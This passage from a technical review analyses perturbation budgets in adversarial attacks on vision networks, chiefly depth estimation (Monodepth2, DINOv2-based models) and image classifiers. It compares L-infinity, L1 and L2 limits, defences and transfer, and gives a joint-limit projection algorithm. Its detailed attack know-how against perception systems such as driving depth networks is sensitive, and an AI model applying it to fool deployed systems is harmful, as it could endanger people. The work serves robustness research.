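| One pattern for all images | 5.00 m | 9.85 m | 13.55 m |
| A new pattern for each image | 5.04 m | 13.29 m | 14.80 m |

FGSM is the strongest of the three at a cap of 0.01 and the weakest at 0.05 and 0.1, so a comparison at only one cap could have favoured either approach.

The weaker attacks in the 0.01 column are weak evidence of how much a cap of 0.01 allows. FGSM raised Monodepth2's mean relative error against measured depth only from 0.112 to 0.133, which makes the network seem fairly robust. But with the same cap, Wong and colleagues made a version of the network predict whole scenes 30% closer or farther with an ARE below 5%. They optimised each perturbation for 500 steps on a single image, whereas FGSM takes one step and the generated patterns come from a network trained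 in advance.

### Pricing a defence in budget

A study that tests several caps can measure a defence by how much larger a cap the attacker needs to reach the same error. Wong and colleagues blurred their perturbed images before giving them to the network. On the 10% targets, the attack then needed a cap of 0.02 to reach an ARE of about 3%, ten times the cap it needed without blurring (0.002).

The tenfold increase in budget probably overstates the protection from the blur, because the attack computed the perturbation before the blur was added. An attacker who included the blur in the optimisation might not need ten times the budget. The figure also applies only to this target and this level of error.

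They also tried adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images. They computed scaling perturbations for the KITTI training images and trained Monodepth2 for 40 epochs to make the same prediction with and without them. Afterwards, the attack's ARE was:

| Target | No effect (farther / closer) | Cap 0.002 after training | Cap 0.02 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% scaling | 4.8% / 5.3% | about 3% | about 2% |
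| 10% scaling | 9.1% / 11.1% | about 7% | about 5% |

The supplement prints 10% for both results at the 0.02 cap, but the 2% figure presumably belongs to the 5% targets. At the small cap, the attack on the 10% targets eliminated only about a quarter to a third of the no-effect error. Even a cap of 0.02 couldn't match the 3% that a cap of 0.002 had achieved on the original network, so the attack would need a cap more than ten times as large to do as well on the retrained network. Wong and colleagues don't make clear whether they recomputed the perturbations against the retrained network. If they didn't, this estimate of the increase is also too high.

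Blurring and adversarial training performed about equally at the smallest cap, but adversarial training was clearly better at larger ones. A possible explanation is that blurring can destroy a faint perturbation but leaves more of a strong one intact.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* provides enough measurements to evaluate two defences for stereo matching. Stochastic resonance averages the network's internal features over slightly shifted copies of the images, and randomised smoothing averages predictions over copies with random noise added. The table gives the mean disparity error under a PGD attack, where disparity is the horizontal offset between matching points in the two images.

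| Cap | No defence | Randomised smoothing | Stochastic resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6.83 | 2.69 | 3.76 |
| 0.005 | 63.97 | 11.06 | 17.98 |
| 0.01 | 131.66 | 62.59 | 44.77 |
| 0.02 | 161.70 | 149.00 | 77.59 |

With stochastic resonance and a cap of 0.02, the error is 77.59. Interpolating between the undefended results gives a cap of about 0.006 for the same error without the defence, so the defence raises the cap an attacker needs by a factor of about 3.3. At a defended cap of 0.005, a similar calculation gives a factor of about 1.9. Randomised smoothing is the better defence at the two smaller caps but the worse one at the two larger caps, which a single factor for each defence would not show.

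The same paper's depth results also depend on the error measure. With the same attack, cap and network, stochastic resonance reversed 19% of the increase in absolute relative error but 68% of the increase in squared relative error, which gives large mistakes more weight.

### Transfer between networks

When an attacker has full access to a network, a larger cap can't weaken the best possible attack, because every perturbation allowed at 0.002 is also allowed at 0.02. This doesn't hold when the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it on another.

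Wong and colleagues tested such transfer between Monodepth2 and its predecessor, Monodepth, which has a similar architecture and training loss. The perturbations became less effective on the other network as the cap increased. The researchers suggest that perturbations computed under a larger cap fit the original network more closely. Perturbations didn't transfer at all between these two networks and PackNet, which uses 3D convolutions and a different loss.

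The two Monodepth networks still shared a weakness that an attacker could exploit. When Wong and colleagues optimised one perturbation against both networks at once, it fooled each about as well as a perturbation made for that network alone, at every cap on the change to each pixel.

Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in untargeted attacks. I-FGSM was more than three times as damaging as FGSM against the ResNet-50 network on which the perturbations were computed. When the perturbations were applied to the ResNet-101 network, however, FGSM raised the RMSE from 4.70 m to 9.59 m, and I-FGSM raised it to only 6.42 m. A white-box result at a given cap is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an attacker without access to the network could do.

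### Caps inside or outside an object

Wong and colleagues also used perturbations to remove a person or vehicle from the predicted scene. They created the target by deleting the object's depths and filling the gap by interpolation from the depths around its outline. When the attack could change the whole image, the perturbation was strongest on the object but extended into its surroundings.

They then restricted where the attack could make changes. If M is a mask with ones on the object and zeros elsewhere, and v is the perturbation, the two conditions are:

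- Inside only: ‖M ∘ v‖∞ ≤ ξ and ‖(1 − M) ∘ v‖∞ = 0.
- Outside only: ‖(1 − M) ∘ v‖∞ ≤ ξ and ‖M ∘ v‖∞ = 0.

The symbol ∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so each condition applies the usual cap on the change to each pixel on one side of the object's outline and allows no change on the other.

When the attack changed only pixels inside an object's mask, it removed some objects completely, including a cyclist, but only the outer part of others. It could also remove parts of an object by changing only pixels outside the mask. Wong and colleagues conclude that the network uses the surroundings to predict an object's depth. Their evidence is example images, not average errors, so it isn't clear how often either version of the attack succeeds.

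The cap ξ has the same value in both conditions, but it allows very different amounts of change. If the object covers 1% of a 640 × 192 image, the attacker can change about 3,700 colour values inside it and about 365,000 outside.

Researchers who study physical attacks often restrict the perturbation to an object too, but with much larger caps. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023) used caps of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on the image of an object and placed the object in 100 randomly chosen background scenes. A cap of 0.2 is 51 grey levels, ten times the largest cap Wong and colleagues used. But if the object fills 1% of the frame, the maximum L1 norm is a tenth of the maximum for a cap of 0.02 on the whole frame, and the maximum L2 norm is the same.

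### Later depth models

Recent capped attacks have mostly targeted depth networks built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image backbone trained without labels. Developers usually keep the backbone fixed and add a small output network (a head) for each task. The published results differ greatly, and larger caps did not produce larger effects.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* ran a 10-step PGD attack with a cap of 8/255 on indoor scenes from the NYU dataset. RMSE rose from 0.396 to 0.645 m with a medium-sized DINOv2 backbone and from 0.373 to 0.588 m with a larger one. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked a small DINOv2 backbone on the same dataset with a smaller cap of 3/255, using 50 steps that directly maximised RMSE. RMSE rose from 0.55 to 6.41 m, which is very large for an indoor scene.

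So a cap less than half as large came with about ten times the error. The smaller backbone may be more fragile, and the two networks had different errors even without an attack. But the medium and large backbones gave similar results, so backbone size seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. The number of steps and the details of the attack are more plausible causes, but these two experiments can't separate their effects.

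Belousov and colleagues also tested defences that process the image before it reaches the network. Blurring raised the error on clean images from 0.55 to 0.68 m, but it limited the error under PGD to 0.74 m. The attacker didn't know about the blur. Another attack, SIA, optimises the perturbation over randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the image so that it survives processing. SIA caused less error than PGD without a defence (4.11 m) but more against blurring (0.92 m). Changing the method can therefore restore some of an attack's effect without raising the cap. The experiment used only one cap, so it doesn't show how much larger the cap would have to be to offset the blur.

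Attackers can damage depth predictions without targeting them. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, computed capped perturbations using only the backbone, with no access to the depth head or to correct depths. Their loss disrupts the backbone's final features and its attention, which determines how much weight it gives to each part of the image. At a fixed cap, disrupting attention worked better against fine-grained tasks such as depth and segmentation, while disrupting the features worked better against classification.

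None of these experiments tested attacks on Depth Anything, a widely used family of depth models that also builds on DINOv2. Its heads and training differ, so its error at a cap of 3/255 or 8/255 could be quite different from the figures above.

Attacks have also become faster to compute. In 2020, Wong and colleagues reassured readers that nobody could compute their perturbations in real time. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) trains a generator to attack VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D scenes from several photographs. The generator produces perturbations in real time, without separate optimisation for each scene. A limit on colour changes doesn't measure this reduction in computing time.

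### How many values change, and by how much in total

A cap leaves open how many colour values change, but additional measurements can narrow this down. Belousov and colleagues report that their attacked images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of roughly 40 decibels, and *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports about the same for DINOv2 attacks with the same cap of 3/255. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the root-mean-square change. For colour values from 0 to 1,

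PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(RMS change),

so 40 decibels corresponds to an RMS change of 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels. No value can change by more than 3 levels, so an RMS of 2.55 is possible only if at least (2.55/3)², or about 72%, of the values change. These attacks clearly used most of the cap across most of the image.

FGSM changes every colour value by the same amount. Wong and colleagues used steps proportional to the gradient, which can leave values with little influence on the predicted depth almost unchanged. They found the largest changes along the edges of objects and on the road, and reported L1 norms, which measure the total change.

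## The L1 norm: adding up the change across the image

Unlike the upper-bound norm, the L1 norm distinguishes a perturbation that changes a few values by the full cap from one that changes all of them by that amount. Wong and colleagues reported L1 norms for several of their depth attacks at a cap of 0.02, ranging from 0.0124 for making a scene look 5% closer to 0.0348 for replacing its depth map with that of a different street scene.

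Wong and colleagues treat each figure as the amount of perturbation needed to reach the target, and so as a measure of the target's difficulty. By this measure, scaling the scene by 10% is harder than scaling it by 5%, making it look closer is about as hard as making it look farther away, and flipping it left to right takes twice as much change as scaling it by 10%. They take the result for flipping as a sign of how hard it is to alter a scene's structure. This interpretation makes sense only if the attack used little more change than it needed, and the published figures suggest that it often used a lot more.

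### What the published figures measure

Wong and colleagues don't define their L1 norm. Their published figures are too small to be plain sums. They also can't all be means per colour value on the 0-to-1 scale, because two of them exceed 0.02, the cap on the change to any one value.

The numbers fit a mean over pixels. If the changes to each pixel's red, green and blue values are added together and the totals are averaged over all 122,880 pixels, the largest possible result is 0.06. This is an inference, and a mean per colour value would also fit if Wong and colleagues measured it after preprocessing enlarged the perturbation. The last two columns of the table assume the mean over pixels.

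| Target | Published L1 norm | Mean change per colour value | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% closer | 0.0124 | 1.05 grey levels | 21% |
| 5% farther | 0.0126 | 1.07 grey levels | 21% |
| 10% closer | 0.0160 | 1.36 grey levels | 27% |
| 10% farther | 0.0161 | 1.37 grey levels | 27% |
| Horizontal flip | 0.0326 | 2.77 grey levels | 54% |
| Different scene | 0.0348 | 2.96 grey levels | 58% |

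The last column also gives the smallest share of colour values that the attack can have changed, on average. No value can move by more than the cap, so an attack that reaches 27% of the maximum must have changed at least 27% of the values.

An early version of the paper misprinted the averages as 0.161 for scaling by 10%, 0.326 for the flip and 0.362 for the different scene, all above the possible maximum of 0.06. When a reviewer of the depth study asked whether noise with a total of 0.362 would be visible, Wong and colleagues replied that the figure should have been 0.0362. The final version has 0.0348. The early version also described the different scene as taking about twice as much change as the flip, but the final figures differ by only 7%.

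### Whether the figures measure difficulty

The attack was not designed to keep the L1 norm small, so each published figure is at best an upper bound on the smallest L1 norm that would produce the same result.

The study's results at smaller caps suggest that these bounds are loose. In the inferred unit, a perturbation with a cap of 0.002 has an L1 norm of at most 0.006, and such perturbations came within about 1% of the targets for 5% scaling. At a cap of 0.02 the error fell below about 0.5%, but the L1 norm was 0.0124, at least twice as large. With a cap of 0.005, Wong and colleagues could scale scenes by up to 20% with what they considered reasonable error. The L1 norm at that cap is at most 0.015, which is less than the 0.0160 they reported for scaling by 10%. The remaining errors weren't equal, so these comparisons aren't exact, but much of the extra change at the larger cap seems to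 have improved the results very little.

Doubling the scaling target from 5% to 10% raised the L1 norm by less than 30%, which supports the same conclusion. When Wong and colleagues reduced a flip perturbation to three quarters, a half and a quarter of its strength, the predicted scene moved smoothly back towards the original. If scaling perturbations behave similarly, halving the 10% perturbation would give roughly 5% scaling with an L1 norm of 0.008, about a third less than the published figure for 5%.

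One possible cause is the loss function. At each pixel, its gradient with respect to the predicted depth has the same size whether the prediction is a metre or a centimetre from the target. With a fixed step size, the updates therefore don't shrink as the prediction approaches the target, and the attack may keep adding changes to the perturbation that hardly help. A different optimiser or fewer steps could give a different L1 norm for almost the same depth map.

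Some evidence suggests that not too much of this is random. In one example, Wong and colleagues took the perturbation that makes the scene look 10% closer and added it to the one that makes it look 10% farther. The two nearly cancelled, leaving a predicted scene close to the original. Perturbations made up mostly of incidental noise wouldn't cancel like this, but a consistent pattern can still be larger than it needs to be.

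The L1 norm also depends on what is in the photograph. Removing a white wall from the predicted scene took much less change than the other flips shown, and the perturbations were generally faint on white surfaces. Wong and colleagues suspected this was because white is at the limit of the colour range, but black is at the other limit and black cars received large changes. They left the question open. A low L1 norm for one image may reflect its white surfaces more than the target.

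The order of the targets is probably still right. At the same cap, replacing a scene took more than twice as much total change as scaling it by 10%, and it still left a larger error (2.4% to 3.4% for the four replacement scenes, compared with less than about 0.5% for scaling). Reducing the replacement error to 0.5% would presumably have taken even more change. The ratios are much less reliable, and they don't measure how much change is needed per unit of damage. A flip can move the predicted depth at a pixel by tens of metres, so a perturbation with twice the L1 norm of a 10% scaling may change the output by far more than twice as much.

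### A reviewer's question about the limit

The same reviewer asked whether Wong and colleagues could limit the L1 or L2 norm instead of the largest change, whether their conclusions would hold, and whether the noise would be more or less perceptible. They replied that limiting the norm over the whole image would let the perturbation concentrate in certain regions, making it hard to guarantee that it would be invisible. Limiting the norm at each pixel would only let the change concentrate in one colour channel, which they expected to remain invisible. They left both kinds of limit for future work.

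An L1 norm of 0.0160 per pixel is a total of about 1,966 over a 640 × 192 image. Turning a black pixel white contributes 3 to the total, so the same norm could come from a change concentrated in about 655 such pixels, a block roughly 26 pixels on each side that anyone would notice.

The other half of the reply is also correct. If the changes to a pixel's three channels may add up to no more than 0.02, no single channel can change by more than 0.02, so every perturbation within this limit also satisfies the original cap. The largest total change the new limit allows is a third of what the original cap allows.

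But this answers only the part of the question about visibility. We don't know whether flips would still take more change than scaling under an L1 limit, or whether the perturbation would still gather along object edges and on the road. An attack with that limit might find a few influential places that the capped attack was not pushed to single out.

### Limiting the total and the peak together

An attacker doesn't have to choose between the two limits. In October 2026, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, gave attacks an L1 budget B and a cap c at once. They worked with image classifiers, and the permitted perturbations of an image x are those with

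- ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B,
- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c,
- every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here the L1 norm is a true sum over colour values. Setting c = 1 gives the ordinary L1 limit, because no colour value can change by more than 1. Lowering c only removes perturbations from the permitted set. It also forces the attacker to spread the budget B, because using all of it requires changing at least B/c values. With B = 4, that is four values at c = 1 and 510 at c = 2/255.

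After each step the attack may have left the permitted set, so the algorithm moves it to the nearest permitted perturbation. If v is the proposed perturbation, the new value at position i is

zᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), max(−c, −xᵢ), min(c, 1 − xᵢ)).

The inner part is a soft threshold. It moves every change towards zero by λ and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. The clip then enforces the cap and the colour range. If clipping alone brings the total within B, λ is zero. Otherwise the algorithm uses bisection to find the λ that makes the total equal B, which works because a larger λ never increases the total.

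Suppose the proposed changes are 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and −0.01, with B = 0.08 and c = 0.04, and the colours are far enough from black and white that the limits on pixel values don't matter. Clipping alone gives 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01. Their absolute values add up to 0.11, which exceeds B. Thresholding with λ = 0.015 and then clipping gives 0.04, 0.035, 0.005 and 0, which add up to 0.08. The largest change stays at the cap because thresholding only reduces it to 0.085. Clipping first and then thresholding to meet the same budget would reduce it to 0.0325 and leave all four changes nonzero. That result is also permitted, but it isn't the permitted point nearest to the proposed changes.

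### Attack success under tighter caps

Shirian and colleagues added this projection to three existing L1 attacks. APGD-L1 is an adaptive form of PGD, SLIDE changes only the 1% of values with the largest gradients at each step, and FMN-L1 searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. They ran each attack for 100 steps against six ordinarily trained classifiers, giving 18 settings. The budget was 4 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. In each setting, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

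| Classifier | APGD-L1 | SLIDE | FMN-L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 2/255 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |

A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in every setting. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change fell by a median of 80%. For example, against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, APGD-L1 succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

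Lowering the 95% threshold to 90% leaves the median cap at 8/255, but raising it to 99% moves the median to 32/255. Shirian and colleagues also compared these budgets with budgets half as large. The larger budget allowed a tighter cap in ten settings and the same cap in the other eight, plausibly because an attacker who can make more total change has more room to spread it across the image.

The "97% of attack success" figure compares each attack with its own uncapped version, which isn't always a strong baseline. Against the ViT-B/16 classifier, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 67.3% with a cap of 4/255 and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. An ideal attack could never gain from a cap, so the uncapped run must have missed perturbations that would have succeeded. The success rate with the 4/255 cap is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the rate with the 32/255 cap. Repeating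 the search narrows such gaps. On ResNet-50, a cap of 64/255 raised APGD-L1's success rate by 4 percentage points after one run and 2 points after five.

The uncapped version of SLIDE used the attack's original projection and the capped versions used the new one, so the difference between them isn't due to the cap alone.

### Equal totals, different perturbations

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and gave an uncapped attack on the same image exactly that L1 budget.

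They compared the results using effective support, the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm. If k values change by equal amounts and the rest stay the same, the effective support is k. For changes of 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0, it is 0.0016/0.0010 = 1.6, which is below 2 because the larger change counts for more. Effective support is at most the number of values changed and at least the L1 norm divided by the largest change. The table gives medians, with the capped result first.

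| Setting | Largest change, capped / uncapped | Effective support, capped / uncapped | Success of matched uncapped attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 | 0.063 / 0.306 | 90 / 37 | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.126 / 0.285 | 55 / 38 | 99.2% |
| ImageNet, APGD-L1 | 0.016 / 0.457 | 1,770 / 215 | 97.0% |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.031 / 0.154 | 981 / 502 | 99.8% |

For APGD-L1 on ImageNet, the typical uncapped perturbation changes some colour value by 117 grey levels, while the capped one changes none by more than four. Both have the same L1 norm, and on 97% of these images both fool the classifier. The L1 norm alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly an attack altered any part of the image.

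The Hoyer measure, one of the sparsity measures used by Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, puts the same ratio on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to compare images of different sizes:

Hoyer measure = (√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) ÷ (√n − 1).

This sparsity measure is 0 when every value changes equally and 1 when only one value changes. At the usual ImageNet input size of 224 × 224, an effective support of 215 values gives about 0.96, and one of 1,770 gives about 0.89. Even the capped perturbations are sparse by this measure, with an effective support of about 1% of the image's 150,528 values.

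The depth perturbations are much more spread out. In the inferred unit, dividing the L1 norm for 10% scaling by the cap gives an effective support of at least 98,000 values, about 27% of the image, and a Hoyer measure of at most about 0.48. The depth perturbations are also much larger in total. A budget of 20 on ImageNet averages 0.03 grey levels per colour value, about a fortieth of the average for 10% scaling. Some of the difference must come from the task, since an attacker flipping one label doesn't have to change a prediction at every pixel.

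### Clipping after the attack

Running the ordinary L1 attack and clipping the result takes less computation and also gives a capped perturbation. Shirian and colleagues tried this on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255.

| Attack | Clipped afterwards | Cap enforced during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN-L1 | 3.8% | 91.9% |

Both methods end with perturbations inside the same limits, but the success rates differ by 45 points for APGD-L1 and 88 for FMN-L1. Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack compensate elsewhere. FMN-L1 probably suffers more because it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so removing any part of it can undo the change. A researcher who saw only the clipped results could easily conclude that the classifier was robust to low-peak perturbations.

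Wong and colleagues' depth attack enforces its cap at every step. Clipping the finished perturbations from their 0.02 experiments to 0.002 would presumably give worse results than the attacks they ran separately at 0.002. The effect on predicted depth would probably shrink gradually, as it did when they scaled down the flip perturbation, but that is harder to notice than a label flipping back.

### Robustly trained classifiers

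The pattern is less regular for networks trained on adversarial examples. Shirian and colleagues tested four of these networks with APGD-L1 and SLIDE, again looking for the tightest cap that kept 95% of the success achieved without a cap.

| Classifier | Norms used in training | APGD-L1 | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64/255 | 64/255 |
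| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | no cap below 1 | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | no cap below 1 | 4/255 |

The median cap is 64/255, compared with 8/255 for the ordinary classifiers. On the two XCiT networks, APGD-L1 couldn't keep 95% of its success under any cap tested, even the loosest, 64/255. Training against small changes to every value may have left large changes to a few values as the main weakness, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SLIDE kept 95% of its success with a cap of 4/255 on one of the same networks.

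The success rates are also low. APGD-L1 fooled the L1-trained network on only 8.7% of images without a cap and 8.4% with one, so the 97% retention is based on a small and perhaps unusual group of images.

### L1 limits in dense prediction

All of this evidence comes from classifiers. L1-limited attacks on depth, flow or segmentation seem to be rare, if anyone has published one. Schmalfuss and colleagues chose an L2 limit for optical flow because it makes the problem differentiable. Of the earlier segmentation attacks that Rony and colleagues review, some use the L-infinity or L2 norm. The others, such as DAG, add up gradients until enough pixels are wrong, without minimising any norm.

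Researchers who want sparse perturbations in dense tasks have mostly limited the number or location of changes rather than penalise the L1 norm. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) comes fairly close to an L1 penalty. Its attack divides the image into patches and combines a squared L2 penalty on the perturbation with a term that favours leaving whole patches unchanged. Such terms usually sum one norm per patch, which amounts to an L1 norm over patches. The paper reports the percentage of pixels changed.

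*Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* limits the share of an object's pixels that may change in its training examples, for instance to a tenth. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the method optimises a smooth substitute. The resulting changes tend to be very large or zero.

An L1 limit may not have the same effect as these counts, because it doesn't force perturbations to be sparse. The same total change can be concentrated in a few values or spread thinly over all of them. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) describes the L1 limit as the closest convex relative of an L0 limit. Convex means that any blend of two permitted perturbations is also permitted, which makes it easier to optimise within the limit.

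Networks that make a prediction for every pixel are still vulnerable to large changes in a small share of the pixels. Song et al. attacked segmentation networks using only their predicted labels, setting each colour channel of the chosen pixels to either 0 or 255. On Cityscapes, changing 3.5% of pixels cut the mIoU of the network PSPNet from 0.793 to 0.057. The mIoU of the network SETR fell much less, from 0.780 to 0.481, with 3.9% of pixels changed.

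An attack that changes few pixels can still make a large total change. If the PSPNet attack's replacements moved each channel by half the colour range on average, its L1 norm was about 0.053 per pixel, one and a half times the figure for replacing an entire depth map. An attack with access to gradients might need less total change.

The joint limit could be applied to depth with the existing projection, because the formula uses only the image and the perturbation. With the cap held at 0.02, an attacker could lower the L1 budget in stages from 1,966, the total used by 10% scaling, and record the ARE at each stage. Repeating this for the flip and the replacement scenes would show whether the targets keep their order when the total change is also limited.

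## Why the same budget buys different errors under different norms

For a small enough perturbation, the change in a network's error is roughly linear in the perturbation. Each norm then gives a simple formula for the largest error an attacker can cause within a budget, and these formulas largely explain why budgets that look equal have unequal effects.

### The largest gain within each limit

Let g be the gradient of the error, which lists how fast the error rises as each colour value rises. A small perturbation δ changes the error by about

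g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible within a budget ε:

- Under a cap, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, in the direction that raises the error. The gain is ε‖g‖₁.
- Under an L2 limit, the attacker changes each value in proportion to its gradient. The gain is ε‖g‖₂.
- Under an L1 limit, the attacker spends the whole budget on the value with the largest gradient. The gain is ε‖g‖∞.

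In each case, the norm applied to g is the dual of the norm that limits δ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the general rule with Hölder's inequality, which bounds g · δ above by ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1.

In an example with four colour values and g = (4, 2, 1, 1), the three limits are set so that changing every value by 0.01 meets each one exactly.

| Limit | Best perturbation | Gain in error |
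|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.01 | (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.080 |
| L2 limit of 0.02 | (0.0171, 0.0085, 0.0043, 0.0043) | 0.094 |
| L1 limit of 0.04 | (0.04, 0, 0, 0) | 0.160 |

The L1 attacker increases the error twice as much as the capped attacker. A random perturbation changes it much less than either. If the attacker randomly moved each value up or down by 0.01, the contributions would partly cancel, and the error would typically change by about 0.047. In a 640 × 192 image whose gradient entries followed a normal distribution, the best capped perturbation would have about 480 times the effect of random changes of the same size.

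*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) gives the best perturbation for the norms in between. Each change is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For p = 1.5 that power is 2, so the changes in the example are in the ratio 16:4:1:1. As p falls towards 1, the perturbation concentrates on the first value.

Real attacks don't always follow this pattern. When Duhme and colleagues attacked classifiers under p-norm limits from p = 1 to p = 2, the perturbations were often sparser around p = 1.3 than at p = 1. They attribute this mainly to using a different algorithm at p = 1, so a perturbation's shape can depend on the optimiser as well as the norm.

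Because colour values must stay between 0 and 1, an L1 perturbation can also spread over more values. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that the best step changes the most sensitive value until it reaches 0 or 1, then the next most sensitive, and so on until the budget runs out. If the first value in the example starts at 0.97 and has to rise, it can use only 0.03 of the budget. The remaining 0.01 goes to the second value, and the gain falls from 0.16 to 0.14.

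At the budgets used for depth, this effect is large. An L1 limit of 7,373 on a 640 × 192 image allows the same average change as a cap of 0.02 per value. No value can change by more than 1, so an attacker who uses the whole budget must change at least 7,373 values. For uniformly random colours, Croce and Hein's analysis suggests about twice as many, or 4% of all values in the image. Most of these values would end up at 0 or 1, and the linear formula is unreliable for such large changes.

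### Limits that are equal per value

To compare norms, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* scales the limits so that they allow the same typical change per value: ε for the cap, √n · ε for L2 and n · ε for L1. These limits are still not equally strict. The proof takes two steps:

1. If no value changes by more than ε, the squared changes add up to at most nε², so the L2 norm is at most √n · ε.
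2. If the L2 norm is at most √n · ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes the L1 norm at most √n times that, or n · ε.

Every perturbation that satisfies the cap therefore satisfies the L2 limit, and every one that satisfies the L2 limit satisfies the L1 limit, but the reverse is not true in either case. With the limits from the example, (0.02, 0, 0, 0) satisfies the L2 limit but breaks the cap, and (0.04, 0, 0, 0) satisfies only the L1 limit.

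The proof holds for any network, linear or not, and any error measure. The best L2 attack always does at least as much damage as the best capped attack, and the best L1 attack does at least as much as either. Any comparison between PCFA, which has an L2 limit, and a capped attack such as I-FGSM has to account for this.

An attacker gains more from the looser limit when the gradient is more uneven. In the linear approximation, the L2 gain divided by the capped gain is √(n/s), where s is the effective support of the gradient, ‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂². For g = (4, 2, 1, 1), s is 64/22, or about 2.9, and the ratio is about 1.17. For normally distributed gradient entries, the ratio is about 1.25. If the effective support is only 1% of the image, the ratio is 10. A gradient that concentrated seems more likely when the attacker targets one small object than a whole scene.

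*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* found that the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional across a set of CIFAR-10 classifiers, whatever the training method. For those networks, converting between an L∞ limit and an L2 limit is close to multiplying by a constant. The same constant may not work for depth or segmentation.

Researchers often use limits that allow different average changes per value. Croce and Hein describe a cap of 8/255 on each value and an L2 limit of 0.5 as standard, and use an L1 limit of 12. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the cap allows a change of up to 8 grey levels at every value, the L2 limit allows a root-mean-square change of up to 2.3 levels, and the L1 limit allows a mean absolute change of up to 1.0 level. None of the three sets of permitted perturbations contains another,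 so no limit is guaranteed to allow more damage than another.

Using the same number for every norm reverses the nesting, and the L∞ cap then allows the widest range of perturbations, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes. With a limit of 0.01 in each norm, the gains in the example are 0.08 for the L∞ cap, 0.047 for L2 and 0.04 for L1.

### From one error to a whole depth map

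A dense prediction network has many outputs, each with its own gradient. The Jacobian J is the matrix that collects them. It has one row per output and one column per input colour value, and each entry is the sensitivity of that output to that input. For a small perturbation,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

For a depth network with a 640 × 192 input, J has 122,880 rows and 368,640 columns, or about 45 billion entries. Attackers rarely need to build it, because backpropagation computes g = Jᵀe directly, where e lists how fast the chosen error rises with each output.

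The operator norm of J is the largest output change, measured in one norm, that an input perturbation of size 1 in another norm can cause. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) lists the value for each pair of norms.

| Input limit | Total output change (L1) | L2 output change | Largest change at one output |
|---|---|---|---|
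| L1 | largest L1 norm of a column | largest L2 norm of a column | largest absolute entry |
| L2 | NP-hard | largest singular value | largest L2 norm of a row |
| Cap | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest L1 norm of a row |

NP-hard means that no known algorithm can compute the value exactly in reasonable time for every large matrix. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which J can stretch a perturbation's L2 norm.

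The best perturbation depends on both the row and the column of this table. Suppose a network has two input values and three output pixels. Raising the first input by one unit raises the first output by 3 and leaves the others alone, while raising the second input by one unit raises all three outputs by 2. With a budget of 1, the best changes to the two inputs are:

| Input limit | To maximise mean error | To maximise root-mean-square error | To maximise error at the worst pixel |
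|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
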